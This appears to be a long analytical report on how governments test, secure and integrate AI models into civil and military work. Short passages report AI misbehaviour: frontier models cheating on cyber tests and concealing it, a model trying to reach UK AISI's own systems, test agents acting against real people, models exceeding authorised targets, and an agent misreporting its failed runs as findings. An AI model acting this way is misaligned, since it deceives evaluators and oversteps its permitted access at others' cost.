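Models also cheat on tests, which can make them look more capable than they are. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that UK AISI tested five frontier models on cyber tasks and all five cheated. Most didn't admit it when asked. In one case, the testers had accidentally set an impossible task. According to UK AISI, the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's own systems, and set off a security alert. So someone has to read a sample of the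 test records before anyone relies on the score.

Governments have an advantage over other testers because they have a great deal of real work to test a model on. If the benefits office runs last month's claims through the model using its usual software, little about the test will look artificial. The office can keep testing after the model enters service by having an expert re-examine a few random decisions every week, without telling the officials or the model which ones.

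### Staff, money and borrowed results

UK AISI calls itself the world's largest government team for research on AI safety and security. It began in 2023 with £100 million, and by 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff. Canada's institute started in 2024 with C$50 million over five years. Both research the risks of AI in general. A state that only wants to check its own model can mostly leave that research to them.

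Computing is a small part of the cost of testing. UK AISI estimates that one attempt at the simulated network cost about $85 with a leading closed model and $46 with GLM-5.2, so ten attempts cost less than $1,000. Most of the money goes on people who can design a test and judge whether the result is meaningful. A team of fifteen at $150,000 each would cost $2.25 million a year, and one server with eight chips, at the $60,000 per chip assumed earlier, would add $480,000. The total of $2.73 million is about 1.5 percent of the $181 million capital cost of the service for 100,000 officials. The team would need several software engineers, a few security specialists and a statistician. It could borrow subject experts and native speakers from the ministries for a few days at a time.

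A team this small can rely on a lot of published work. UK AISI has studied more than 30 frontier systems and offers Inspect, its software for building and running tests, for free. In June 2026 it also released its Engineering Playbook, along with parts of the software it uses for its own evaluations, and a five-language test of whether AI systems admit to being AI. It has cooperation agreements with Australia and Germany. Results on hacking or biology should apply fairly well to any state with the same weights, although the K3 assessment used a hosted version before the weights were public. Only the state itself can supply results on its own languages, records and installation.

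A state that tests dangerous abilities also has to contain them. In August 2026 UK AISI reported that some of its test agents, which had internet access, had taken sustained action against real people outside their task. It paused its riskiest cyber tests. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that by 1 October the institute had restricted internet access, added live monitoring and reviewed the design of its tests. By then it could resume most of the work. UK AISI has the largest team in the world and still needed help from Britain's national cyber agency to make these changes, so a team of fifteen should probably leave such tests to others.

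An analyst can learn a lot from whether a government's testers ever find problems. An independent team will sometimes delay a model or publish an embarrassing result. If a government only quotes the developer's scores, it probably has no such team or ignores the one it has.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) gave developers a common scale for protecting weights. Each level describes the strongest attacker the defences should be able to stop.

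| Level | Attacker | Approximate resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One capable person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state agencies on routine operations | A hundred people, a year, $10 million |
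| 5 | The most capable agencies on their top priorities | A thousand people, several years, $1 billion |

RAND judged in 2024 that companies could not yet reach level 5 and would need help from national security agencies to do so. Developers have since used the scale to set targets. Google DeepMind's safety framework of February 2025 recommends levels from 2 to 4, depending on what a model can do. In May 2025, Anthropic introduced stronger protections for its most capable models, including approval by two people for access to the weights, but said they weren't designed to stop the most sophisticated state attackers.

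A government faces those attackers routinely, because rival intelligence services already try to enter its networks. If it holds a secret model at level 2, it should assume that any rival with a level 4 agency can have the model too. The rival only has to break in to get an identical copy, which it can then search at leisure for weaknesses to use against the state that still depends on the model. The state loses any advantage it expected from having a better model, and it may not find out for years.

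Every additional copy raises the risk. If thieves have a 5 percent chance of success at each site in a year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of ten sites loses the weights is:

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40 percent

A developer deciding whether to license its weights to a foreign government has to make the same calculation, because the weights are most likely to be stolen from the least secure holder. Developers therefore have good reason to offer governments that can't show at least level 3 or 4 security access through an interface or a locked installation, rather than the weights themselves.

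### Protecting the copy

Many of RAND's recommendations limit the number of copies of the weights and the number of people who can reach them. The state keeps the weights in one or two monitored places and encrypts them in storage. Ordinary users and most engineers can send requests to the model but can't read the weights. Two people have to approve any exception. Some newer chips can also keep the weights encrypted until they reach a protected area of the processor, so even an administrator of the machine can't see them.

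The model file's size makes it slow to steal over a network. At its busiest, the service for 100,000 officials writes about 90,000 tokens a second, which is 0.37 megabytes a second at four bytes a token. If the state limits all outgoing traffic from the model's servers to that rate, a file as large as K3's 1,561 gigabytes would take seven weeks to leave, even if the thief used the whole allowance and no official got an answer. The theft could take less time, because a thief may settle for part of the file, but the limit still gives the people watching the network time to notice. The limit doesn't stop an employee from walking out with a disk, so the building also needs guards and searches.

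A developer or state can also mark the weights by making each holder's copy slightly different, so that it can trace a copy that turns up elsewhere. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) compared three defences built into the model and found this one the most promising, because it takes few resources and is reasonably hard to remove. Marking can't prevent a theft, but it may make a holder more careful.

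Much of this is unnecessary for an ordinary copy of an open-weight model, since a rival can download K3 as easily as the state can. The state still has to make sure that nobody alters its copy. It should compare the checksum with the developer's each time it loads the weights, and apply the same control to the chat template, the serving software and the harness, because a small change to any of them can redirect an agent even if the weights are intact. Software updates are a particular risk. In the SolarWinds attack, discovered in 2020, a Russian intelligence service reached about 18,000 organisations through one supplier's routine updates. Trying each update on a separate test installation first gives some protection.

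The state's own additions may be worth more to a rival than the model. If engineers retrain K3 on intelligence reports, the new weights can reproduce parts of those reports, so they need the same classification as the reports. The records of what officials ask are even more revealing, because they show what a government is worried about and what it doesn't know. A ministry that uses a public model therefore needs to protect these records more carefully than the model's original weights.

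## Connecting the model to government work

The benefits office now has a model that runs well and has passed its tests. Officials can ask it questions, but it can't open a claim and isn't part of the procedure for deciding claims. To change the service, the office has to choose a task, obtain the data, build a harness, give it access to existing software, alter the procedure, train staff and measure the result. This will probably take longer than installing the model did.

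### Choosing the task

The best first tasks come up often and produce results that someone can check quickly. Drafting decisions on welfare claims is a good first task, because the office issues hundreds of them a day and can check the drafts against decisions in closed cases. Writing a ten-year welfare strategy is a poor choice, since the office does it only once and nobody will know for years whether the draft was good.

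Many governments buy a general assistant instead and leave staff to find uses for it. Britain did this with Microsoft 365 Copilot, which adds an AI assistant to Word, Excel, Outlook and Teams. The Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) covers 1,000 licences the department gave out in late 2024. Licence holders used the assistant an average of 72 times each over 63 working days, and only 30 percent of them used it on a typical working day.

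*UN agency tests alternative to major cloud giants* (Sabin, 2026) describes the UN Development Programme's plan for pilots in five countries, each based on a specific problem that the government proposes. One possible project would analyse scans from about 200,000 patients while the health data stay under government control. The agency planned to judge the pilots on cost, ease of use and whether officials think the technology is worth scaling, so a pilot could meet all three criteria without speeding up any patient's diagnosis.

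Published benchmarks are of limited help in choosing a task. GDPx, a recent test of professional work, deliberately leaves out government. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) explain in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that they chose fields where the strongest models are most valuable, and that many tasks already don't justify the price of the best model. Much routine office work may be among those tasks, so the benefits office should also try a smaller model on form letters before reserving its best chips for them.

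### Data and old systems

The office's records system can supply 2,000 files a day. Suppose the system dates from the 1990s, prepares files in overnight batches and stores claimants' letters as scanned images, while another agency holds the income data. If the system has a programming interface, the model's harness can request each file directly, but many old systems have none. The office could instead copy all the records into a new database every night, but then the model may work from a claimant's old address, and the office has a second set of sensitive files to protect.

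An agent can also operate the old software through its screens, clicking and typing as a clerk would. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer work, at about 40 minutes a task. Fetching a file should be much quicker. If each file takes five minutes, seven agents working around the clock could fetch another 2,000 a day. This is a useful stopgap, but a change in screen layout can break it, and someone has to catch the cases where the agent opened the wrong claimant's file.

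British auditors and members of parliament have found these problems throughout government. In a 2023 National Audit Office survey of 87 public bodies, 62 percent named access to good-quality data as a barrier to using AI. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee reported in March 2025 that an estimated 28 percent of central government's computer systems were outdated, and that 21 of the 72 highest-risk systems still had no funding for repairs.

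Estonia dealt with this step long before it had language models. Since 2001 its agencies have exchanged data through a common system called X-Road. Each agency keeps its own database, and its software answers signed, encrypted requests from other agencies with permission. The system logs every request, and for many registers citizens can look up who has viewed their records. A benefits office that wanted to give an AI agent income data could use a connection its ordinary software already relies on. X-Road doesn't make the records correct, though. Estonia was also a small country with few old systems to replace when it started.

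### What the harness adds

In the benefits office, the harness fetches the claim, adds the relevant rules, and lets the model call a program that calculates the award. It then checks that the draft has all the required parts and puts it in an official's queue. It also controls what information the model keeps from one step to the next, which can matter more than the choice of model.

ARC-AGI-3 shows how large this effect can be. The test puts a model into unfamiliar turn-based games without telling it the rules or the goal. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent with the organisers' standard harness and 100 percent with one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon rose from 49.8 to 97.5 percent.

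ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference using an earlier version of Astra. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes down. The adapted one also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and summarises long sessions so that they fit in the context window. Astra scored 96.7 percent for $23,457 with the adapted harness and reasoning switched off, compared with 62.7 percent for $26,098 with the standard harness and maximum reasoning. On games Astra solved with both harnesses, the adapted one was 3.66 times as fast and used 49 percent fewer tokens.

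The organisers of ARC-AGI-3 keep the standard harness because it lets them compare different companies' models on equal terms. OpenAI objects that any such test also measures the software around the model. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8 percent on the official setup, which discarded the model's reasoning after every action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the tripled scores to retaining the reasoning and summarising old material. Both sides have a point, but a ministry cares most about the score it can achieve with the best harness it can build.

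The evidence is weaker for practical work. OpenAI launched Astra with an updated Codex harness, and together they finished tasks in Mind2Web, a test of errands on websites, 1.9 times as fast as the existing setup with GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra also cut the time per task on OSWorld 2.0 from about 75 minutes to 40, nearly the same ratio, so the new model may account for most of the gain. Kimi K3's two almost identical scores on DeepSWE, mentioned at the start, also suggest that changing between two good harnesses makes little difference. The big losses come when a harness doesn't pass on something the model needs, such as its earlier reasoning or the error message from a failed tool. A ministry should check for these gaps before it pays for a better model.

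### Permissions

Copilot can draw on any work file that its user has permission to open. In large organisations, this often includes folders that have been left open to everyone. An official might never find the disciplinary records in one of these folders by browsing, but Copilot can find them in seconds. An office therefore has to clean up its file permissions before it switches Copilot on.

An agent can change records, so it needs tighter limits than a chat assistant. The benefits office could let the agent read only the claim it is working on and write only to a drafts folder. The records system would accept a final decision only from an official's own account. If engineers give the agent an administrator's account to save time, one mistaken instruction could alter thousands of awards.

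Models have become better at respecting limits, but the office shouldn't rely on that. OpenAI tested whether its models would go beyond the authorised target when a task was difficult or impossible. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 37.6 percent on the alignment tasks in GDPx, four times the previous best, largely because it asked for permission before acting in healthcare and insurance tasks and didn't leak personal data. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, quotes this result but still considers the model badly aligned and warns that it often misjudges what the user wanted. A score of 37.6 percent still leaves many failures for the records system to block.

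### Three British trials

The best-documented evidence from civil government comes from Copilot trials that began in late 2024. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions surveyed users and a comparison group of staff without licences (DWP, 2026). The Department for Business and Trade asked its licence holders to keep a diary for a week. The UK government's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* covered 20,000 staff in twelve organisations.

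| | DWP | Department for Business and Trade | Cross-government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licences | 3,549 | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| Responses from users | 1,716 | 300 diaries | Self-reports |
| Comparison group | 2,535 non-users | A few colleagues, for interviews and short tasks | None |
| Time saved per person per day | 19 minutes | About 25 minutes (calculated) | 26 minutes |

The Department for Business and Trade published savings per task, not per day. Its analysts subtracted time spent on output that nobody used and on extra work people did only because they had the assistant. This reduced the average saving on data analysis from 2 hours to 0.6 hours. The adjusted savings average about 26 minutes per task when weighted by how often each task appears in the diaries. The 300 people recorded 1,411 usable tasks in the week, or 0.94 each per day, so the average saving was roughly 25 minutes per person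 per day.

The three trials roughly agree on how much time people think they save. They aren't fully independent, because both departments also took part in the cross-government experiment. All the estimates are self-reported, and most users were volunteers. DWP adjusted for differences in job, grade and enthusiasm for AI, which may help explain why its figure is lowest, but it had no measurements from before the trial. It also left out frontline staff, such as those in job centres, so its results offer little evidence about people who decide claims.

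The departments' findings differ on what the saved time produced. DWP's users reported better work and more time for planning and projects. The Department for Business and Trade found no robust evidence of higher productivity, and colleagues without licences hadn't noticed any improvement. Some of its users spent the time on strategic work, and others on training or a lunchtime walk. But the department says productivity wasn't a key aim and it collected little data on it, so its result isn't evidence that productivity stayed the same.

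The benefits in its observed tasks were uneven. People with the assistant summarised reports more accurately and took 12 minutes 37 seconds on average, against 41 minutes 34 seconds without it. They made slides almost eight minutes faster, but scored 1.5 out of 5 for accuracy, against 5 for the others. In Excel they were both slower and less accurate. Only eleven people took part in total, and current models are far better at spreadsheets than those of 2024, so the exact figures matter less than the method. An assessor who didn't know who had used the assistant marked the work, which is much better evidence than asking people whether they felt faster.

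Training mattered, though it is hard to say how much. At the Department for Business and Trade, people who had spent at least two hours teaching themselves were significantly more satisfied with Copilot, while attending the department's own sessions made almost no difference. People who like a tool will also spend more time learning it, so the satisfaction may have come first. DWP's users learned mostly by trial and error and from colleagues, and wanted training for their roles. Some staff at the Department for Business and Trade confused Copilot with a separate free version and avoided using it for permitted work. A benefits office would do better to train officials on its own closed claims and give them some drafts with deliberate errors to find.

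### Changing the procedure

Each of the forty officials in the benefits office decides 15 claims in a 7.4-hour working day, or about one every half hour. If an assistant saves each official 19 minutes a day, and they spend all of it on claims, the office will issue about 26 more decisions a day on top of its usual 600, an increase few claimants would notice.

The office gains far more if it changes the procedure. If the draft shows the evidence for each step, so that an official can check it in fifteen minutes, the same staff can issue 1,200 decisions. If instead the law allowed small awards without an individual signature, and 60 percent of claims were small, 1,500 decisions would need only 600 signatures. The office would have to check a random sample of the unsigned awards, and someone would have to be accountable for the mistakes.

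Faster decisions can also move the backlog to the appeals team. If claimants appeal against one decision in twenty, an increase from 600 to 1,500 decisions a day raises the number of appeals from 30 to 75. An office can also make the opposite mistake of keeping every old step. If the rules still require an official to repeat the calculation by hand, the model's draft saves hardly any time.

To measure the result, the office should count correct decisions, waiting times and successful appeals, and it should choose at random which officials get the new system first. The number of people it needs in each group is approximately:

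n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ ÷ δ)²

Here σ is how much output normally varies between officials, δ is the improvement the office wants to detect, and the two constants give it an 80 percent chance of detecting that improvement at the usual significance level. If σ is 20 percent and δ is 4.3 percent (19 minutes in a 7.4-hour day), each group needs about 340 people. An office with forty officials can't measure a gain that small, but it could easily detect a doubling. DWP had enough licences to run such an experiment if it had assigned them at random.

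An outside analyst can check whether a government has connected a model to its benefits service. If it has, published waiting times should fall without a rise in successful appeals. If officials still copy text between a chat window and an old records system, the government has bought an assistant but has not yet integrated it with the service.

### Buying and staffing

The hardware pays for itself if the ministry turns a fifth of the time saved into useful work. Spread over four years, the $181 million capital cost of the service for 100,000 officials comes to about $50 million a year with electricity, or $500 per official. If an official costs $60,000 a year, saving 19 minutes a day is worth about $2,600 a year. Integration and training are extra, and they may well cost more than the chips.

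A model can be out of date by the time procurement rules allow officials to use it. American agencies can generally use a cloud service only after it has been approved under FedRAMP, a federal security programme. In August, Kelley (2026) reported in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* that agencies had gained access to GPT-5.6 through a version of ChatGPT that already had this approval. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra the following month. Approving a service once and then adding new models to it is much faster than repeating the approval for each model, though the agency must still test each new one.

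A contract that names one model and a fixed list of features will cause trouble within months. A ministry should ask for the right to switch models, advance notice of changes, and complete logs. It should also own the harness code, the instructions to the model and the test cases. If the contractor keeps them, the ministry will have to pay for the same integration again when it changes supplier.

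Governments often use contractors because they can't hire enough specialists. According to the Public Accounts Committee, about half of the digital and data roles that the British civil service advertised in 2024 went unfilled. A British government review published in January 2025 found that contractors cost about three times as much as equivalent civil servants. On that ratio, a ministry could double its engineers' pay and still spend a third less than it would on contractors. Pay scales usually prevent this, and other staff may resent it. Contractors still make sense for short-term work, but a ministry needs some engineers of its own to judge what the contractors deliver and maintain it after they leave.

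A small government team can run a public AI service. *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) describes a French website where people ask two unnamed models a question and vote for the better answer. It began as a "State startup", a small in-house project supported by the culture ministry and the government's digital directorate. The team adapted existing open-source code and used free computing credits from several companies. It later rebuilt the software to handle more traffic and began paying for its own inference by the token. By February 2026 the site had collected more than 600,000 prompts and 250,000 votes. But the service was new and didn't need user accounts or a connection to old records, so the team avoided what would be the hardest part of the job for a benefits office.

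### Can the model do its own integration?

The most serious objection to all this is that a capable model could write the harness, connect the databases and replace the old software itself, so a state may need little besides the model and some chips.

Two large software projects in 2026 support this view. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Jarred Sumner, 2026) describes how one engineer supervising Claude took 11 days to move Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from one programming language to another. Bun had about 535,000 lines of code. GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines in about three and a half months. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that one engineer, backed by a team, did most of the work, with an AI bill of about $120,000. The engineer estimated that the rebuild would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

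That is at most 15 cents a line. At the same rate, the AI bill for rewriting a five-million-line government system would be $750,000, which is very little for a project of that size. Models can also build their own tools. When ARC Prize let GPT-6 Astra run code, the model wrote a separate set of programs for each game, including one to find its way through a maze and another to check its predictions. Testers at the newsletter Latent Space used Astra for more than 20 billion tokens of practical work and called it one of a new class of "fully capable AI Engineers".

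But the rewrites had advantages that much of a ministry's work lacks. In both cases a working program already existed, and the engineers knew what it was supposed to do. They could also change it without asking another agency. At 500 lines an hour, one person would need more than six months to read Bun's code, so the engineer had to rely mainly on tests to find mistakes. A benefits office can also test a new system by running last year's claims through it and the old one and comparing the awards. When the awards differ, someone has to find out whether the new program has a bug or the old one has been applying the law wrongly.

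Epoch AI found a different weakness when it tested models on its own staff's work. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that in October Epoch gave six models eleven realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting research articles. The two best models met 65 percent of the requirements that Epoch sets for employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that Epoch would have rejected or sent back every one of those pieces of work if a person had submitted it. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit too low, so 22 percent of the runs produced no answer, and it then presented the failures as a finding about the models it was testing. An agent that made the same mistake with benefit records might report that a fifth of claimants had no income when their files had failed to load.

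Epoch repeated the exercise in November, and Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the employee standard. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although the two are about level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. The best average had risen by 17 points in under a month, so this part of the case against the objection may soon be out of date. Epoch already partly automates one kind of simple chart that it used to include in the test.

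Other obstacles don't depend on how good the model is. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, calls Fable 5.2 "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, but notes that using a computer is only one of many tasks in most jobs. Someone in the benefits office has to persuade the tax authority to share income data, negotiate with the union, and ask parliament to change the rule on signatures. An agent can draft the letters, but the tax authority needs an agreement with a body that can legally receive the data. If an agent broke into the tax database instead, it would have no right to use the data.

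| Work | What agents can do | What people still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Harness and connections | Write and test most of the code | Approve each connection and the access it gives |
| Old software | Translate it and compare the results with the original | Decide which old behaviour the law requires |
| Poor data | Find duplicates, gaps and contradictions | Contact claimants and settle disputed facts |
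| Procedure | Draft alternatives and estimate their effects | Change the law, the rules and people's duties |
| Training | Answer questions and produce practice cases | Give staff time to learn and back those who reject a draft |
| Buying | Draft contracts and compare bids | Sign, pay and take responsibility for the choice |
| Measurement | Analyse the results | Choose what counts as success and who gets the system first |
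| Decisions | Prepare the case | Sign where the law requires it, and answer for mistakes |

Agents can therefore replace a large share of the programmers whom governments find hard to hire. They make officials who know the benefit rules more valuable, because someone has to tell the agents what the system should do and notice when it does something else. A state with such officials and a few good engineers could now do in months what used to take a large contractor years. Without them, it can generate as much code but won't know which parts to trust.

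## Putting the model to use in armed forces and intelligence services

Like the benefits office, an army has to connect a model to its data, software and procedures. But much of an army's data is secret, it may lose power and communications at any moment, and an opponent is trying to make the system fail. Political scientists have long studied why some armed forces get more out of a new technology than others, and the best-known theory predates today's AI models.

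### Adoption-capacity theory

Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory, set out in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), is that a state needs both the money to buy or build a new technology and an organisation that can change its recruiting, training and operations to suit it. The theory covers major changes in how leading armed forces fight, not just new weapons.

An innovation's financial intensity depends mainly on its unit cost, and is lower if the technology also has civilian uses. Organisational capital, an armed force's capacity to change, is much harder to observe. Yale Review of International Studies' *Book Review* explains how Horowitz estimates it from three indicators. The first is how broadly the force defines its main job in internal documents, since a broad definition leaves more room for new methods. The second is how much it budgets for experiments. The third is its age,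 measured from the last change of regime or lost major war, on the assumption that older organisations are more rigid. To estimate how much organisational capital an innovation requires, Horowitz looks at how much the first adopter had.

The more money or organisational capital an innovation requires, the more slowly it should spread. A state that tries to adopt it should succeed only if it has enough of both, so a rich state can't make up for a rigid army by spending more. Lin-Greenberg, in *Emerging Technology + International Security*, a set of MIT lecture slides, gives these predictions:

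| Money required | Organisational change required | Example | Spread | Effect on the balance of power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Chemical weapons | Fast | Small and short-lived |
| High | Low | Nuclear weapons | Medium | Tends to favour existing powers |
| Low | High | Blitzkrieg (fast attacks combining tanks and aircraft) | Medium | Threatens existing powers |
| High | High | Aircraft carriers | Slow | Gives the first mover a long advantage |

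Aircraft carriers are one of the book's main cases, and *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (Horowitz, 2018) summarises it. The British navy invented the carrier in 1918, but it was the best in the world at using battleships, so it wanted carriers mainly to launch aircraft that would spot targets for its battleships. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships and realised that a carrier could be a mobile airfield with its own striking power. Knowing this wasn't enough for later navies. The Soviet Union tried for decades to master carrier warfare and failed, and China was only starting to become competent in 2018, after two decades of work. Launching and recovering aircraft while coordinating with the rest of a fleet is very difficult, however good the ship is.

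Most countries never tried to acquire aircraft carriers. They much preferred to counter carriers with submarines and anti-ship missiles, according to Air University Press's review of the book *The Diffusion of Military Power*. A state that can't match a rival's military AI may make a similar choice and spend its money on jamming, decoys and attacks on data centres.

### Criticisms of the theory

The Yale reviewer's main complaint is that the theory can become circular. If we can't measure organisational capital well, we may conclude that a navy had enough of it just because the navy succeeded. The reviewer also objects that the theory treats adoption as all or nothing, which makes France's single, smaller carrier look like a failure. A third objection is that the theory ignores how badly a state wants something, since North Korea built nuclear weapons even though its economy is one of the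 world's poorest.

The sharpest dispute is over Horowitz's test of the theory on suicide bombing, which covered 233 terrorist groups. The theory predicts that older groups will be slower to adopt the tactic. In *The spread of military innovations*, Gilli and Gilli (2014) found that the case no longer supported the theory once they corrected problems in the research design. Horowitz had calculated each group's age by subtracting its founding year from 2006, so a group that formed in 1983 and lasted one year counted as 23 years old. Horowitz defended the measure by arguing that the theory's core prediction is about whether a group formed before or after the tactic appeared in the early 1980s. In *Authors’ Response*, Gilli and Gilli pointed out that 18 of the 41 groups that adopted suicide bombing were founded after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Some of these groups may have formed because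 they wanted to use the tactic, in which case their youth would not explain why they adopted it.

Gilli and Gilli still think that organisational problems slow the spread of military innovations in general, including drones. Their criticism is mainly about measurement. Anyone judging a state's ability to use military AI should look for evidence that doesn't depend on the outcome, such as training budgets and promotions, and should ask separately whether the state wants the capability.

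### AI compared with electricity

In the 2018 article, Horowitz compared AI to electricity or the combustion engine because it can improve many different weapons and organisations. If military AI stayed close to commercial AI, it would spread quickly and narrow the gaps between armed forces. Railways had spread quickly because merchants wanted them as much as generals did. But if the most important military uses needed secret research or enormous computing power, the leading armed forces would keep their advantage for longer. Horowitz also expected AI to meet less resistance when it helped people do their existing jobs than when it threatened high-status ones such as fighter pilot.

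Ding and Dafoe, in *Engines of power* (2023), question whether a general-purpose technology narrows the gaps. They argue from the history of electricity that such a technology affects armed forces in many areas at once, takes decades to spread through them, and has much of its effect indirectly, by making industry more productive. Armed forces benefit most when they can draw on a strong civilian base of engineers, firms and infrastructure.

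In 1904, during its war with Japan, Russia pioneered electronic countermeasures in combat by jamming Japanese radio signals. But its electrical industry was weak, and it couldn't go on to use electricity across its armed forces as Britain did. By Ding and Dafoe's calculation, Russia took until 1930 to generate as much electricity per person as Britain had in 1910. Russia might have lagged because it was poorer and worse at adopting anything new. To test this, Ding and Dafoe look at submarines, a narrower technology of the same period, and find that Russia kept pace with Britain.

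The comparison with electricity probably overstates how long AI will take, because power stations had to be built, whereas a state can have Kimi K3 running within days. The comparison is better evidence about what happens once the model is running. An army with one impressive AI system and few civilian engineers to draw on may, like Russia, be unable to repeat the success in supply, maintenance, communications and weapons production.

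### From a model to a working headquarters

Suppose an army corps headquarters receives 20,000 reports a day, averaging 1,000 tokens each, and wants a model to read them, combine them with the results of image-recognition software and suggest targets. The reports amount to about 230 tokens a second. At the rate assumed earlier for officials' questions, one server with eight B300 chips could handle more than thirty times as much.

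Armed forces need extra hardware because they normally keep top-secret data on separate networks from less secret data. If the corps works at three levels of secrecy, with a main and a reserve site for each, it needs six servers to do the work of one. At $60,000 a chip, the 48 chips in those servers cost about $2.9 million, which is little for an army. Security approval may be a greater obstacle. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, says in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon takes months.

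The headquarters also needs data that the model can use, such as drone video, radio intercepts, maps and the positions of its own troops. Suppose its drones photograph 10,000 vehicles a day, of which 100 are enemy rocket launchers. The image software recognises 95 percent of the launchers and mistakes 2 percent of the other vehicles for launchers:

correct alerts = 0.95 × 100 = 95

false alerts = 0.02 × 9,900 = 198

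Only about a third of the alerts are correct, even though the software sounds very accurate. It is still useful, because analysts who need three minutes per picture can check the 293 alerts in under 15 hours of combined work. Checking all 10,000 vehicles would take 500 hours. If commanders skipped the check to save time, they would fire at two wrong vehicles for every launcher.

The next task is to link the system to the people who act on its suggestions. Suppose it takes an hour to find a target, confirm it, get approval and pass the coordinates to an artillery battery. If finding the target takes 20 minutes of that hour, instant detection would save only a third of the time. Shortening the other 40 minutes depends on links between the intelligence, command and artillery systems, which different companies may have built decades apart.

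Doctrine, the agreed way of fighting, also has to change. Officers need to know when they may rely on the model's suggestions and what their staff should do with the time saved. A corps with 40 missiles a day can't strike 400 targets, so it may gain more from using the model to choose better targets or plan ammunition deliveries than from using it to find more targets. Operators have to learn the model's typical mistakes, and the army has to keep repeating this training because soldiers change posts every few years.

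An army can learn little from peacetime tests about how well the system will work against an enemy. Suppose an enemy with 100 launchers starts hiding them under nets, and recognition falls from 95 to 60 percent. The screen will still show 60 real launchers, with no sign of a fault, and the headquarters will discover the other 40 only when they fire. An army should therefore have a skilled team try to fool the system in exercises, and it should regularly check a sample of the pictures that the software rejected.

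In war the corps may lose its link to a distant data centre. It could carry a server in a truck, but at the 2.6 kilowatts per chip estimated earlier, eight chips would use about 500 kilowatt-hours a day. A diesel generator would burn roughly 150 litres to produce that, and its heat and noise could help the enemy find the headquarters. A smaller model on a laptop would be less capable but easier to keep running. The staff also need to practise working without either model.

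An intelligence service avoids some of these problems. Its analysts mostly work in permanent buildings, and a model that translates and summarises intercepts helps them with the job they already do. By Horowitz's argument, they should adopt it faster than a combat unit. Their main difficulty is that each analyst may see only the secrets they need to know. The loose file permissions that cause trouble with Copilot in an ordinary office could expose a protected source in an intelligence service.

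Such a service can also draw on people from industry. In March 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Israel's signals intelligence agency, Unit 8200, had trained a language model on a huge collection of intercepted Arabic conversations, with help from reservists who worked at leading technology companies. Few countries have such reservists to call up, which supports Ding and Dafoe's emphasis on the civilian base.

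### The United States replaces Claude

The Maven Smart System, built by the American company Palantir, shows how long this kind of work takes. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to analyse drone video. From 2020 the army's 18th Airborne Corps tested and changed the software in a long series of exercises. A 2024 study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reported that about 20 people using Maven could do targeting work comparable to that of a cell of more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The corps made this comparison itself, and not in a controlled test. Still, a corps doesn't get close to such a result without reorganising its staff. By May 2025 Maven had more than 20,000 users.

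Language models came later, and the first approved for the Pentagon's classified networks was Anthropic's Claude, in late 2024. It summarised and analysed information but was not connected to weapons. Anthropic then refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. On 3 March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk and ordered the Pentagon and its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products within six months. Federal courts have since ruled both ways on the designation. The most recent decision, on 25 September, upheld it, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

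The order showed how hard it can be to remove an embedded model. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that swapping one model for another was simple, but the work built around Claude was a problem. According to Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026), Palantir had used Anthropic's coding tool to build many of Maven's prompts and workflows and would have to rebuild parts of the software. Developers were going to lose agents they had made to search large amounts of data, and some staff went back to searching by hand in Excel. Others delayed because they expected the two sides to settle. One contractor's chief executive predicted that certifying replacement systems could take 12 to 18 months.

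| Date in 2026 | Progress |
|---|---|
| 3 March | Hegseth orders a six-month phase-out |
| 17 March | The Pentagon's chief AI officer says it will take over a month to start moving off the tools used in operations in Iran |
| 10 September | A senior official says about 90 percent of the move is complete, and that Maven's part was finished months earlier |
| 5 October | The BBC reports that the Pentagon has stopped using Anthropic's products |

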